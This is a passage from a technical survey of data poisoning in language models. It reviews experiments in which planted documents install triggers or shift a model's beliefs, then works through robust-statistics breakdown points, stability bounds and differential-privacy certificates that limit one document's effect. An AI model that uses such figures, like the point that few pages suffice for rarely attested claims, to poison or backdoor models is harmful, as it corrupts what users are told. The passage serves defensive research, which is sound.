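*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) summarizes a study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with false medical claims made harmful answers significantly more likely, while scores on standard medical tests stayed about the same. In a training set the size of the one used for Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.001 percent would be 2.6 million tokens, or around 5,000 documents of the length Slocum and colleagues used. This conversion is only a rough guide, because percentages predicted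 success poorly across model sizes in the trigger experiments.

Shifting a model's general attitudes may take less text than teaching it specific false facts. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, fine-tuned models on sets of 100 passages about animals, each a sentence or two long. In a model with a billion weights, passages that expressed high certainty left a stronger preference for pro-welfare answers than passages that expressed low certainty. The gap was 0.19 in log-probability per token, about a quarter of the model's initial preference. In a model with 7 billion weights, the gap almost disappeared.

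In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, all written from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable. The models then chose replies expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question that the training had not covered. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies and 11 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet, so labeling the text as an example only halved its effect.

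Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used a much larger corpus to change what Qwen3-32B assumed about its users. After training on 12,358 documents describing AI users as mostly exploitative, the model attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for versions trained on other descriptions. Its stated beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up only 1 percent of the training tokens.

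### Exactly one document

There is much less direct evidence about the effect of a single document. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, each with 124 million weights. Early in training, when the updates were largest, they replaced one row of one batch in 24 of the models with text containing a 194-token passage. The models learned the passage from that one exposure and then lost it. The change moved the weights by up to 44 percent of the distance between runs with different random seeds. But along a straight line between the altered and unaltered weights, the error rose only 3 percent as much as it did between runs with different seeds, which suggests that the models remained close variants of each other. One document can therefore move the weights a long way without necessarily changing much of what the model does.

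In the OLMo experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one exposure had a small average effect, but the effect was widespread across the thousands of documents. In 85 percent of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than a matched document that the researchers had left out.

A few exposures to one text can also affect answers on other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested 1,320 short texts, one at a time, by inserting each into 20 to 40 consecutive batches during further training. After training on a story that linked joy with vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as a possible color of polluted water. This spillover occurred mainly when the model had given a text's key word a probability below 1 in 1,000 before training on that text. The pattern was already visible after three exposures spaced 20 batches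 apart. However, each batch held only eight texts, so the inserted text had far more weight in an update than a document has in pretraining.

None of these three experiments measured a belief. There appears to be no published experiment that changed a single document in pretraining and then asked the model a range of questions about what the document said. Noise is one reason. If a belief varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, measuring the effect of one document with a standard error of half a point would take 200 independent runs with the document and 200 without it. Pairing runs that share a seed and data order, as Banaei and colleagues did, should reduce that number, but each pair still requires training a model at least twice from the point where the document appears.

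Experiments that change many documents give a rough lower bound on how much a single document can change a model. In the bushfire study, replacing 100 neutral passages with false ones raised the share of answers asserting arson arrests by 39 percentage points. Replacing the passages one at a time would produce the same total change, so at least one of the 100 replacements would raise the share by at least 0.39 points. This figure applies to a small fine-tuning set and is uncertain because it comes from 36 answers.

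## Breakdown points and one-document sensitivity

An upper limit on how much one document can change a model's beliefs requires a proof, because nobody can test every document an adversary might write. Statisticians have proved such limits for much simpler learners, which turn a list of numbers into a single estimate.

Suppose nine records give a mill's height as 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 18 meters. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 14. If a clerk mistypes the last record as 1,800, the mean jumps to 212 and the median stays at 14. An adversary who can replace any one record with any number can push the mean as far as they like, but can move the median no further than 13 or 15.

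### Influence and breakdown

Frank Hampel introduced two measures of this difference in a 1968 thesis. The first is the influence function, which Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Take an estimator $T$ and data with distribution $F$, mix in a small share $t$ of contamination at a single value $z$, and see how fast the estimate moves:

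$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\Delta_z\big) - T(F)}{t}$$

Here $\Delta_z$ is the distribution that always gives the value $z$. For data with mean $\mu$, the mixture has mean $(1-t)\mu + tz$, so the influence of $z$ on the mean is $z - \mu$, which grows without limit as $z$ moves away from $\mu$. The influence of $z$ on the median is $\pm 1/(2f)$ no matter how far away $z$ is, where $f$ is the density of the data at the median. In a large sample of $n$ records, one record shifts the estimate by about its influence divided by $n$.

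The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all $z$. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, it is infinite for the mean and about 1.25 for the median. Contaminating 1 percent of such data can therefore move the median by only about 0.0125.

A derivative is only reliable for small changes. In a later *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel recalls looking for a simple indication of how far to trust the approximation, and settling on the breakdown point, the amount of contamination at which the estimate can go to infinity. Hampel's rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The median of normal data, which breaks down at 50 percent contamination, fits the rule fairly well. At 12.5 percent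 contamination the median can move by 0.18, and the influence function predicts 0.16. At 40 percent it can move by 0.97, almost twice the predicted 0.50.

Hampel defined the breakdown point for distributions. David Donoho and Peter Huber popularized a version for actual samples in 1983, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write in essentially this form:

$$\mathrm{BP}(T, x) = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{m : \sup_{y} |T(y) - T(x)| = \infty\Big\}$$

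The supremum covers every data set $y$ that differs from $x$ in at most $m$ records. For the nine heights, the breakdown point is 1/9 for the mean and 5/9 for the median. Some authors define the breakdown point as the largest share of bad records that an estimator can withstand, rather than the smallest share that ruins it. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) uses this convention, which gives 0 for the mean and 4/9 for the median.

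The breakdown point also depends on whether an adversary replaces records or adds them. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) compares the two cases. To move the median of the nine heights without limit, an adversary must replace five records or add nine. Planted web pages are usually additions, so an attacker needs as many of them as there are honest pages, while someone who can edit existing pages needs to change only a majority.

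### Moving an estimate by a set amount

A belief is a probability, so it can never move by more than 1 and, by the letter of the definition, never breaks down. Davies and Gather point out that anyone who knows the possible range of an estimate can likewise achieve a breakdown point of 1 by cutting off values outside it. He (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, objects that such constructions are mathematically legitimate but miss the purpose of the concept, which is to find the smallest amount of contamination that makes an estimate uninformative. For example, planted pages could raise a model's belief in a false date from 1 to 99 percent, and the definition would still not count this as breakdown.

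The threshold breakdown point avoids this problem because it concerns a move of a chosen size, $\eta$. Ke and Avella Medina derive exact formulas for it and for its inverse, the $m$-sensitivity, when the estimator balances the pulls of the observations. Such an estimator, called an M-estimator, picks the value $\hat\theta$ at which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i - \hat\theta) = 0.$$

The score $\psi$ gives each observation's pull as a function of its signed distance from the estimate. The formulas assume that $\psi$ never decreases and passes through zero. For the mean, the pull equals the signed distance. For the median, the pull is $+1$ for any value above the estimate and $-1$ for any value below.

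To push such an estimate up as far as possible with $m$ replacements, an adversary removes the $m$ smallest values and puts $m$ values infinitely high, where each pulls upward with the maximum force $\psi(\infty)$. The estimate can rise by $\eta$ only if the pulls at the new position still add up to at least zero. With the values sorted from $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(n)}$, the largest possible rise is

$$\eta^{+}_{m/n} = \max\Big\{\eta \ge 0 : \sum_{i > m} \psi\big(x_{(i)} - \hat\theta - \eta\big) + m\,\psi(\infty) \ge 0\Big\}.$$

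Solving the same inequality for $m$ gives the threshold breakdown point for an upward move:

$$\mathrm{BP}^{+}_{\eta} = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{m : m \ge \frac{-\sum_{i > m} \psi\big(x_{(i)} - \hat\theta - \eta\big)}{\psi(\infty)}\Big\}.$$

The formulas for downward moves are symmetric. The $m$-sensitivity is the larger of the two shifts, and the threshold breakdown point is the smaller of the two fractions.

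For the median of the nine heights, suppose the adversary replaces $m = 3$ records, those of 10, 11 and 12, with enormous numbers. At a candidate estimate of 17, the records from 13 to 16 pull down with a total force of 4, and the record of 18 and the three planted records pull up with the same force, so the pulls balance. At any higher estimate, the record of 17 would also pull down, so three replacements can move the median by at most 3 meters, from 14 to 17. Four replacements can move it by 4 meters. With five, the planted records outnumber the four original ones that remain, and the median can rise without limit.

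These numbers depend on the data, unlike the median's classical breakdown point. If the nine heights were 10 to 14 and 24 to 27, replacing the lowest record could move the median from 14 to 24. *Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference* (Avella-Medina, 2018) distinguishes local sensitivity, the largest effect of one change on a given data set, from global sensitivity, the largest effect of one change on any data set. The median's local sensitivity is 1 for the original heights and 10 for the two-cluster heights, and its global sensitivity is infinite.

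Ke and Avella Medina reanalyzed a real trial that compared the blood pressure of 10 men who took calcium with that of 11 who took a placebo. The original data showed no significant benefit. Changing one measurement could make the benefit significant at the usual 5 percent level, but not at the much stricter 0.1 percent level. So the number of documents needed to change a conclusion depends on how close the evidence already is to the threshold for that conclusion. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) uses such counts to turn robust estimators into ones that hide whether any one record is in the data.

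### Limiting the pull of each record

The median is hard to move but uses its data inefficiently. With normally distributed data, it needs about 57 percent more observations than the mean to reach the same precision. Huber's estimator is a compromise that gives each observation a pull equal to its distance from the estimate, up to a cutoff $c$:

$$\psi_c(r) = \max(-c, \min(c, r))$$

With a cutoff of 1.345 standard deviations, it needs only about 5 percent more observations than the mean. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that estimators with a symmetric loss and a bounded score that never decreases have a breakdown point of 1/2, as the median does. The cutoff determines how far the estimate can move before that point. Setting it to 5 meters for the nine heights gives these largest shifts:

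| Records replaced | Mean | Median | Huber's estimator, cutoff 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | No limit | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | No limit | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | No limit | 4 | 6.3 |
| 5 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

On the original records, Huber's estimator with this cutoff equals the mean, because every record lies within 5 meters of 14. It differs from the mean only when a record lies far from the rest.

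Median-of-means limits a record's influence by splitting the records into groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages. With the nine heights in three groups, one false record can change only one average, so the estimate stays within the range of the other two. Two false records in different groups can move the estimate without limit, so the breakdown point is 2/9.

The damage a single false record can do depends on how the records are grouped. If the groups are 10 to 12, 13 to 15 and 16 to 18, their averages are 11, 14 and 17, and one false record can move the estimate by 3 meters. If the groups are (10, 14, 18), (11, 15, 16) and (12, 13, 17), all three averages are 14, and one false record can't move the estimate. Any number of false records in the same group can do no more harm than one. The method also works for documents if we train a model on each group and use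 the model's answer in place of the average.

### Stability of trained models

Learning theorists have their own limit on global sensitivity, called uniform stability. In *Stability and Generalization* (2002), Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff call a learning algorithm uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any possible test example by at most $\beta$.

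They proved that $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for a class of learners that minimize a convex (bowl-shaped) loss plus a penalty on large weights. The following version shows why. Suppose the learner chooses weights $w$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where the loss $\ell$ on each example is convex and never has a slope steeper than $L$. Replacing one example changes the slope of the whole expression by at most $2L/n$. The slope at the old minimum was zero, so it is now at most $2L/n$ there. The penalty makes the slope change by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of distance, so the new minimum can't be far from the old one:

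$$\|w' - w\| \le \frac{2L}{\lambda n}$$

With $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing one example can move the weights by at most 0.2 if there are 1,000 examples, and by at most 0.0002 if there are a million.

Developers train large models in batches with a form of stochastic gradient descent, rather than by solving for a minimum. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) analyzes stochastic gradient descent. For a smooth convex loss, with one example per update and a small enough step size $\alpha$, swapping one example changes the weights by at most $2\alpha L$ at the update that uses it, and later updates can't increase the difference. The limit after a single pass through the data is therefore still $2\alpha L$, and more data doesn't lower it unless the steps also get smaller.

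If the loss isn't convex, later updates can widen the gap. Each update can multiply the gap by up to $1 + \alpha s$, where $s$ is the largest rate at which the slope of the loss can change. Even if $\alpha s$ is only 0.01, the gap could grow by a factor of about $10^{43}$ over 10,000 further updates, which makes the limit useless. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved a better limit by assuming that the steps shrink in proportion to $1/t$ at update $t$. Their limit still falls as the data grows, but more slowly than $1/n$ if the number of updates also grows.

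Large neural networks violate most of these assumptions. Their loss is not convex, and adding a penalty on large weights doesn't make it convex. No known bound on the gradient holds for every document and every setting of the weights. Developers rarely shrink the step size as fast as $1/t$. Many also use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. A document with a small gradient can therefore still cause a sizable change in a weight that other documents seldom affect. A long document may also contribute to several updates.

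Because these proofs fail, nobody can get a useful limit for an ordinary language model just by entering the size of its training set into one of the formulas. Their failure doesn't show that one document has a large effect, though. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, replacing a single row of training text changed the model's weights a lot but seemed to leave its behavior mostly intact.

### The documents that bear on a question

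Even a learner that satisfies all the assumptions runs into a problem with rare facts. Suppose one weight $w$ represents the learner's answer to a question, with $+1$ for one answer and $-1$ for the other. Of the $n$ documents in the corpus, $k$ give the answer $+1$ and the rest don't mention the subject. With squared error as the loss, the learner minimizes

$$\frac{k}{2n}(w-1)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad w = \frac{k}{k + \lambda n}.$$

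For a million documents and $\lambda = 0.01$, ten documents that all agree produce an answer of only 0.001, so neither one document nor all ten together have much effect on this learner. For the model to learn from them, the developer has to lower $\lambda$ until $\lambda n$ is no longer much larger than ten. If $\lambda n = 1$, the answer is 0.91, and changing one of the ten documents to $-1$ lowers it to 0.73. That drop is $2/(k + \lambda n)$, so adding unrelated documents doesn't reduce it if $\lambda n$ stays at 1.

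Bounding each document's pull with a Huber score doesn't remove this dependence on $k$. Avella-Medina gives a formula for linear regression in which an observation's influence is its bounded pull multiplied by the inverse of the average information in the data. If only $k$ of the $n$ observations bear on a coefficient, and each carries one unit of information about it, the average is at most $k/n$. An observation with pull $c$ can then have an influence of $cn/k$ or more. Since it makes up only $1/n$ of the data, $n$ cancels out and its effect on the estimate is about $c/k$.

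The breakdown point follows the same pattern. A theorem from Davies and Gather limits the breakdown point in regression by the largest group of observations that carry no information about some coefficient or combination of coefficients. Mueller and Schaefer describe the size of this group as the identifiability parameter. If all but $k$ of the observations belong to it, then

$$\mathrm{BP} \le \frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor \frac{k+1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

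where the brackets mean rounding down. With nine relevant documents in a corpus of a million, changing five is enough, or 0.0005 percent of the data. With one relevant document, changing that document is enough.

The proof uses a symmetry. Suppose ten pages put a mill's height near 10 meters, and an adversary adds 100 meters to the figures on five of them. The same ten pages would result if all of them had originally put the height near 110 meters and an adversary had subtracted 100 from the other five. No estimate can be close to both original heights, so one of the two adversaries must succeed. The theorem covers only estimators that are equivariant, which here means that adding some amount to every relevant figure adds the same amount to the estimate. It doesn't apply to a reader who knows that village mills are never 110 meters tall, or who knows which publishers to trust. Davies and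 Gather also mention an estimator that always returns zero and so never breaks down, which shows why a high breakdown point isn't enough.

The relevant sample size for a belief is the number of documents that bear on the question. If nine pages answer the question and a model follows the majority, changing five of them is enough to determine its answer, however large the corpus is. Showing that adversaries control less than a thousandth of a percent of the training data therefore gives very little assurance about questions that only a few pages answer.

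### Why planted documents may act by number

This argument may explain why Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of planted documents regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. Hardly any clean documents had anything to do with the trigger phrase, so enlarging the corpus added unrelated text but no competing evidence. Their experiments didn't test this explanation.

On this view, the number of planted documents needed should stay constant as the corpus grows only for claims that the rest of the data doesn't address. For a well-known fact such as the capital of France, a larger corpus usually contains more pages that give the right answer, so the number needed should rise. Planted documents as a percentage of the pages about France's capital might then predict success quite well. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to replace existing beliefs, which is consistent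 with this view, but their experiments did not vary how many pages supported the true claim.

The analogy with the median also has limits. It doesn't explain why the attack took 250 documents rather than one, since a single record sets the median when there are no others. Gradient descent learns slowly, so the count probably depends on how many exposures a model needs to learn anything, as well as on how much text opposes the planted documents. Relevance is also a matter of degree in a neural network. In the OLMo experiment, adding some arXiv papers made others more probable too. Clean text can also matter by spacing the planted documents further apart, as it may have done in *Homeopathic Learning*.

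A direct test would plant a fixed number of documents making a false claim, then independently vary the number of documents that contradict the claim and the amount of unrelated text. If the interpretation is right, adding contradicting documents should weaken the attack much more than adding the same amount of unrelated text.

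## Differential privacy as a limit on one document's effect

Differential privacy changes how the model trains, which avoids the problems that defeat the stability proofs. The training program limits each record's influence and adds random noise, so that the result would have been nearly as likely if any one record had been left out. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose data is in a database, but the mathematics works just as well for limiting a planted document's effect.

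### The definition

Let $M$ be a training procedure that takes a data set and returns a model, with some randomness along the way. It is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta.$$

The set $S$ can be any group of models, such as those that give 1851 as the year the bridge opened. Suppose 1 training run in 1,000 produces such a model when nobody has planted a page. If $\epsilon$ is 2 and $\delta$ is negligible, planting one page can raise that to at most about 7.4 runs in 1,000. The condition covers every pair of neighboring data sets, so it also covers pages nobody has written yet.

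The term $\delta$ allows for rare events in which the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ fails, and it must be very small. Consider a learner that picks each document with probability one in a million and adopts every claim in the documents it picks. It satisfies the definition with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million, but it would pick about 1,000 documents from a collection of a billion. Avella-Medina therefore considers only values of $\delta$ far below one divided by the number of records.

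A guarantee that covers adding or removing one record allows a factor of $e^{2\epsilon}$ for a replacement, which counts as two changes.

### What the definition means for beliefs

The definition limits the probabilities of sets of models, whereas a belief is an average over training runs. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove that the limit carries over to averages. Let $X$ be the probability that one trained model gives to a claim, averaged over the questions, and let $X'$ be the same quantity after one document changes. The mean of $X$ equals the area under the curve of $\Pr[X > a]$ as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. The definition limits every point on that curve, so

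$$b(D') = \int_0^1 \Pr[X' > a]\,da \le \int_0^1 \big(e^{\epsilon}\Pr[X > a] + \delta\big)\,da = e^{\epsilon}\,b(D) + \delta.$$

The same argument applies to disbelief, $1 - b$, which gives another upper limit on the belief:

$$b(D') \le 1 - e^{-\epsilon}\big(1 - b(D) - \delta\big).$$

Whichever limit is lower applies. At $\epsilon = 2$, the value Google reports for its language model VaultGemma, one document can raise a belief of 0.1 percent to at most 0.74 percent, but it could raise a belief of 50 percent to 93 percent. With a negligible $\delta$, the limits for several values of $\epsilon$ are:

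| Belief without the document | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.74% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% | 74% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% | 93% | 99.98% |

The largest move these limits allow is $(e^{\epsilon} - 1)/(e^{\epsilon} + 1)$, which is 76 percentage points at $\epsilon = 2$. Ensuring that no document can move any belief by more than 10 points requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.2. A guarantee at $\epsilon = 2$ gives good protection against a planted claim to which the model would otherwise assign a very low probability, but little protection on a yes-or-no question that the model is uncertain about.

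These limits hold for every claim and every set of questions, including questions written after training. This follows from what Avella-Medina calls immunity to post-processing, which means that any computation on a private result keeps the guarantee if it doesn't use the data again. Fine-tuning on other documents therefore preserves the guarantee. Retrieval can break it, because the search may return the planted document.

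Developers usually release one trained model, though, and a single model can be far from the average. An average belief of 0.74 percent could mean that nearly every run produces a model that gives the false claim about that probability, or that 7.4 runs in 1,000 produce models that give it a probability of 100 percent and the rest give it zero. With that average, no more than 1.5 percent of runs can produce a model whose belief is above 50 percent, but a developer who trains once can't tell from the guarantee whether their run was one of them.

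The noise also has to be unpredictable. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the training data, the learning method and the distribution of the noise, but not the random numbers the program will draw. If the attacker could predict those numbers, training would be deterministic to them and the guarantee would no longer protect against them.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The usual way to train a neural network privately is a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. It repeats four steps:

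1. The program builds a batch by including each record independently with a small probability $\gamma$.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy sum and adds the privacy cost of the update to a running total.

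Clipping enforces the limit on gradients that the stability proofs assume. It has to apply to each record's gradient separately, because clipping the summed gradient for a whole batch would still let one record determine most of the sum's direction.

Clipping limits how much a document directly changes the weights, but doesn't by itself limit the document's effect on the whole training run. Once the weights differ from those of a run without the document, each honest document's clipped gradient can differ between the two runs by up to $2C$, so later updates can widen the gap.

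This can happen in a model with one weight. Suppose the loss has two valleys with a ridge between them. The model answers "no" in one valley and "yes" in the other, and later training takes the weight to the bottom of whichever valley it is in. The weight starts 0.1 units from the ridge on the "no" side. A planted document's gradient, clipped to a length of 1, pushes it 1 unit toward "yes". Without noise, adding the document therefore changes the model's final answer from "no" to "yes" and its belief from 0 to 100 percent, even though the gradient was clipped.

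Now suppose the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 units to that update. The model ends at "yes" in 49 percent of runs without the document and 62 percent with it. The later updates can't widen this gap, because they depend on the document only through the noisy weights. The noise would limit the effect of a single honest document just as much, but ten documents that all push toward "yes" would still produce "yes" in more than 99.9 percent of runs.

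The last step, accounting, combines the values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ from all the updates into a total. Avella-Medina gives the simplest rule, which is to add them up. This greatly overstates the total because it ignores that the program draws new noise each time. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a more exact method and tests it on image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, each photo joined a batch with probability 0.00256, the clipping limit was 1 and $\sigma$ was 3.

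With settings like these, according to the paper, random sampling has almost the same effect as using every photo in every update with noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$, about 1,170 in this case. One photo can therefore shift an update by at most 0.00085 standard deviations. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 updates. If the shifts simply added up, the total would be 2.7 standard deviations. But the noise is independent from one update to the next, so the total grows with the square root of the number of updates and comes to only $\mu = 0.048$. The corresponding limit on a belief is

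$$b(D') \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(b(D)) + \mu\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. By this approximation, one photo could raise a belief of 50 percent to at most 51.9 percent.

That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the CIFAR-10 photos. The classifiers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, without any privacy protection. Similarly, if a developer used private training only to fine-tune a language model, the guarantee would not limit the effect of documents in the pretraining data.

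### Several planted documents

Someone who can plant one document can usually plant more. To get a limit for $k$ documents, we can change them one at a time and apply the one-document limit at each step. If $b_0$ is the belief before any changes and $b_k$ the belief after $k$ of them, then

$$b_k \le e^{k\epsilon}\,b_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}.$$

Researchers call this group privacy. At $\epsilon = 2$, the factor for 250 documents is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, so the guarantee provides no useful limit on an attack like the one Souly and colleagues tested. The $\delta$ term also grows quickly. If $\delta$ is one in a million, that term alone exceeds 1 at eight documents, so the limit is useless even for a belief that starts at zero.

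Ma and colleagues invert the rule to find the smallest number of records that an attacker has to change. Ignoring $\delta$, multiplying a belief by $\tau$ provably requires changing at least $\ln(\tau)/\epsilon$ records. This lower bound is very low. At $\epsilon = 2$, raising a belief from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, a 500-fold increase, requires changing at least four documents.

More exact accounting for Gaussian noise gives better limits. If one document can shift the result by $\mu$ standard deviations, $k$ documents can shift it by about $k\mu$, which has the same effect as dividing the noise by $k$. A shift of 0.45 corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 2 with a $\delta$ of about one in a million. For a belief that starts at 0.1 percent, the two methods give these upper limits:

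| Planted documents | Limit from the factor $e^{k\epsilon}$ | Limit from Gaussian accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% | 0.41% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 40% | 4.1% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 20% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

The Gaussian limit weakens more slowly but gives no protection against 250 documents. To guarantee that 250 documents can't raise a belief from 0.1 percent to more than 50 percent, a developer would need an $\epsilon$ of about 0.025 by the basic rule or about 0.04 by Gaussian accounting. Either would require far more noise than $\epsilon = 2$.

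An attack can fail even when the guarantee no longer rules it out. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two simpler kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the function it minimizes and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attacks worked when the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the theorems allow. Differential privacy may protect better in practice than the proofs guarantee, or stronger attacks may exist that nobody has tried.

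### Certificates for individual answers

For many purposes, it is enough to know that the most common answer would stay the most common. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, use differential privacy to prove this for individual predictions. They train many private models on the same data with different random noise, give each one the same input, and count the answers. Statistical confidence limits give a lower bound $p_1$ on the true share of the leading answer and an upper bound $p_2$ on the share of the runner-up. The certificate is the largest $k$ such that no $k$ changes to the data could make the runner-up as common as the leading answer.

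For example, suppose 99 percent of models give one answer and 1 percent give another. At $\epsilon = 2$, the basic rule certifies the leading answer against only one change, because two changes could reduce its share to 45 percent. Gaussian accounting at the same $\epsilon$ certifies it against five changes.

The 2026 paper on backdoor attacks gets larger certificates by using the whole privacy profile of the training method, meaning the smallest valid $\delta$ for every value of $\epsilon$. If $\delta_k(\epsilon)$ is the profile for $k$ changes, the leading answer is safe when

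$$\max_{\epsilon}\, e^{-\epsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta_k(\epsilon)\big) + \max_{\epsilon}\, e^{-\epsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta_k(\epsilon)\big) > 1.$$

The left-hand term is the lowest share the leading answer could fall to, and the other term is 1 minus the highest share the runner-up could reach. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when the leading answer still wins in the worst case. The method checks each combination of additions and removals separately, such as three additions and two removals for $k = 5$, because checking them together would give a weaker result.

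On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this method certified more correct answers than the accounting in earlier work. More passes through the data weakened the certificates, because each pass adds to the privacy loss. Under the Gaussian approximation, with the CIFAR-10 settings and eight passes, an answer that leads by 99 percent to 1 percent is safe against about 48 added or removed photos, roughly 0.1 percent of the training set. An answer that leads by 70 percent to 20 percent is safe against about 14.

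*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also corrects an error in Liu and colleagues' group-privacy theorem. The theorem assumes that several planted records can shift an update no further than one can, but $r$ clipped gradients in the same batch can shift it $r$ times as far. Liu and colleagues used this theorem to report certificates more than twice as large as those from earlier methods, so the comparison is unreliable until someone repeats it with the correct formula.

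The 2026 method can also certify an answer when an attacker changes both the training data and the test input, for example by planting a trigger in the data and then including it in the input. This requires adding noise to the test image too, and it covers only small changes to the image. A trigger phrase in a prompt is a different kind of change, so the image results don't directly apply to it.

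Certificates of this kind are expensive because estimating the shares means training many models. Even if 1,000 models all gave the same answer, a developer could conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that the answer's true share was above 99.3 percent. Training 1,000 small image classifiers is manageable, but few developers could afford to train a large language model that many times. The certificate would also apply to the models' most common answer rather than to any one model.

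### Robust estimators and private ones

The counts behind the breakdown point can also produce private estimates. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, start with any robust estimator and count, for each possible output $t$, the smallest number $m(t)$ of records that someone would have to change to make the estimator return $t$. They then draw an output at random with

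$$\Pr[\text{output} = t] \propto e^{-m(t)\,\epsilon/2}.$$

Changing one record changes every count by at most 1, so each output's weight changes by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon/2}$. The total of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so the method is $\epsilon$-differentially private. Hopkins and colleagues independently proposed the same construction.

The nine mill heights range from 10 to 18 meters, with a median of 14, and the output can be any whole number from 1 to 50. Moving the median to 13 or 15 takes one changed record, moving it to 12 or 16 takes two, and moving it outside the original range takes five. At $\epsilon = 2$, the private estimate is 14 meters 41 percent of the time and within a meter of that 72 percent of the time, but 11 percent of the time it is below 10 or above 18 meters. Privacy reduces accuracy much less when many records bear on a question. With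 eleven records at each height, 99 in all, moving the median to 13 or 15 takes six changes, and the private estimate is 14 about 99.5 percent of the time.

The reverse direction follows from group privacy. If a private estimator makes a serious error with probability $\beta$ on clean data, then after $k$ corruptions that probability is at most $e^{k\epsilon}\beta$. For example, if $\beta$ is one in a million and $\epsilon$ is 2, six corrupted records can raise the probability to at most 16 percent, but with seven the formula gives no guarantee because the bound exceeds 100 percent.

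Asi and colleagues combine the two directions to show that, for estimating a single number under mild conditions, the best error of a private estimator is about the same as the best error achievable when roughly $\log(n)/\epsilon$ of the $n$ records are corrupted. The result also holds for problems with a small, fixed number of dimensions. With a million records and $\epsilon = 2$, the number of corrupted records is about seven, up to a constant factor. The median can withstand corruption of almost half of its records, so privacy alone gives weak protection by the standards of robust statistics.

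Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021) explain in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* that differential privacy and robustness aren't equivalent in general. A privacy guarantee has to hold for every data set, whereas a robust estimator only has to work on data that mostly comes from a well-behaved distribution. For example, the median is stable for the evenly spaced mill heights but not for the two-cluster ones. Privacy also limits the influence of ordinary records, while a robust estimator may not.

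Avella-Medina shows that adding the right amount of noise can make estimators with bounded influence private, but that some private estimators have unbounded influence in large samples. One example is the mean after clipping values at $\pm\log n$. Replacing one of $n$ records moves this mean by at most $2\log(n)/n$, so a little noise can hide the change. But the cutoff rises with $n$, so in the limit an extreme record has as much influence as it does on the ordinary mean.

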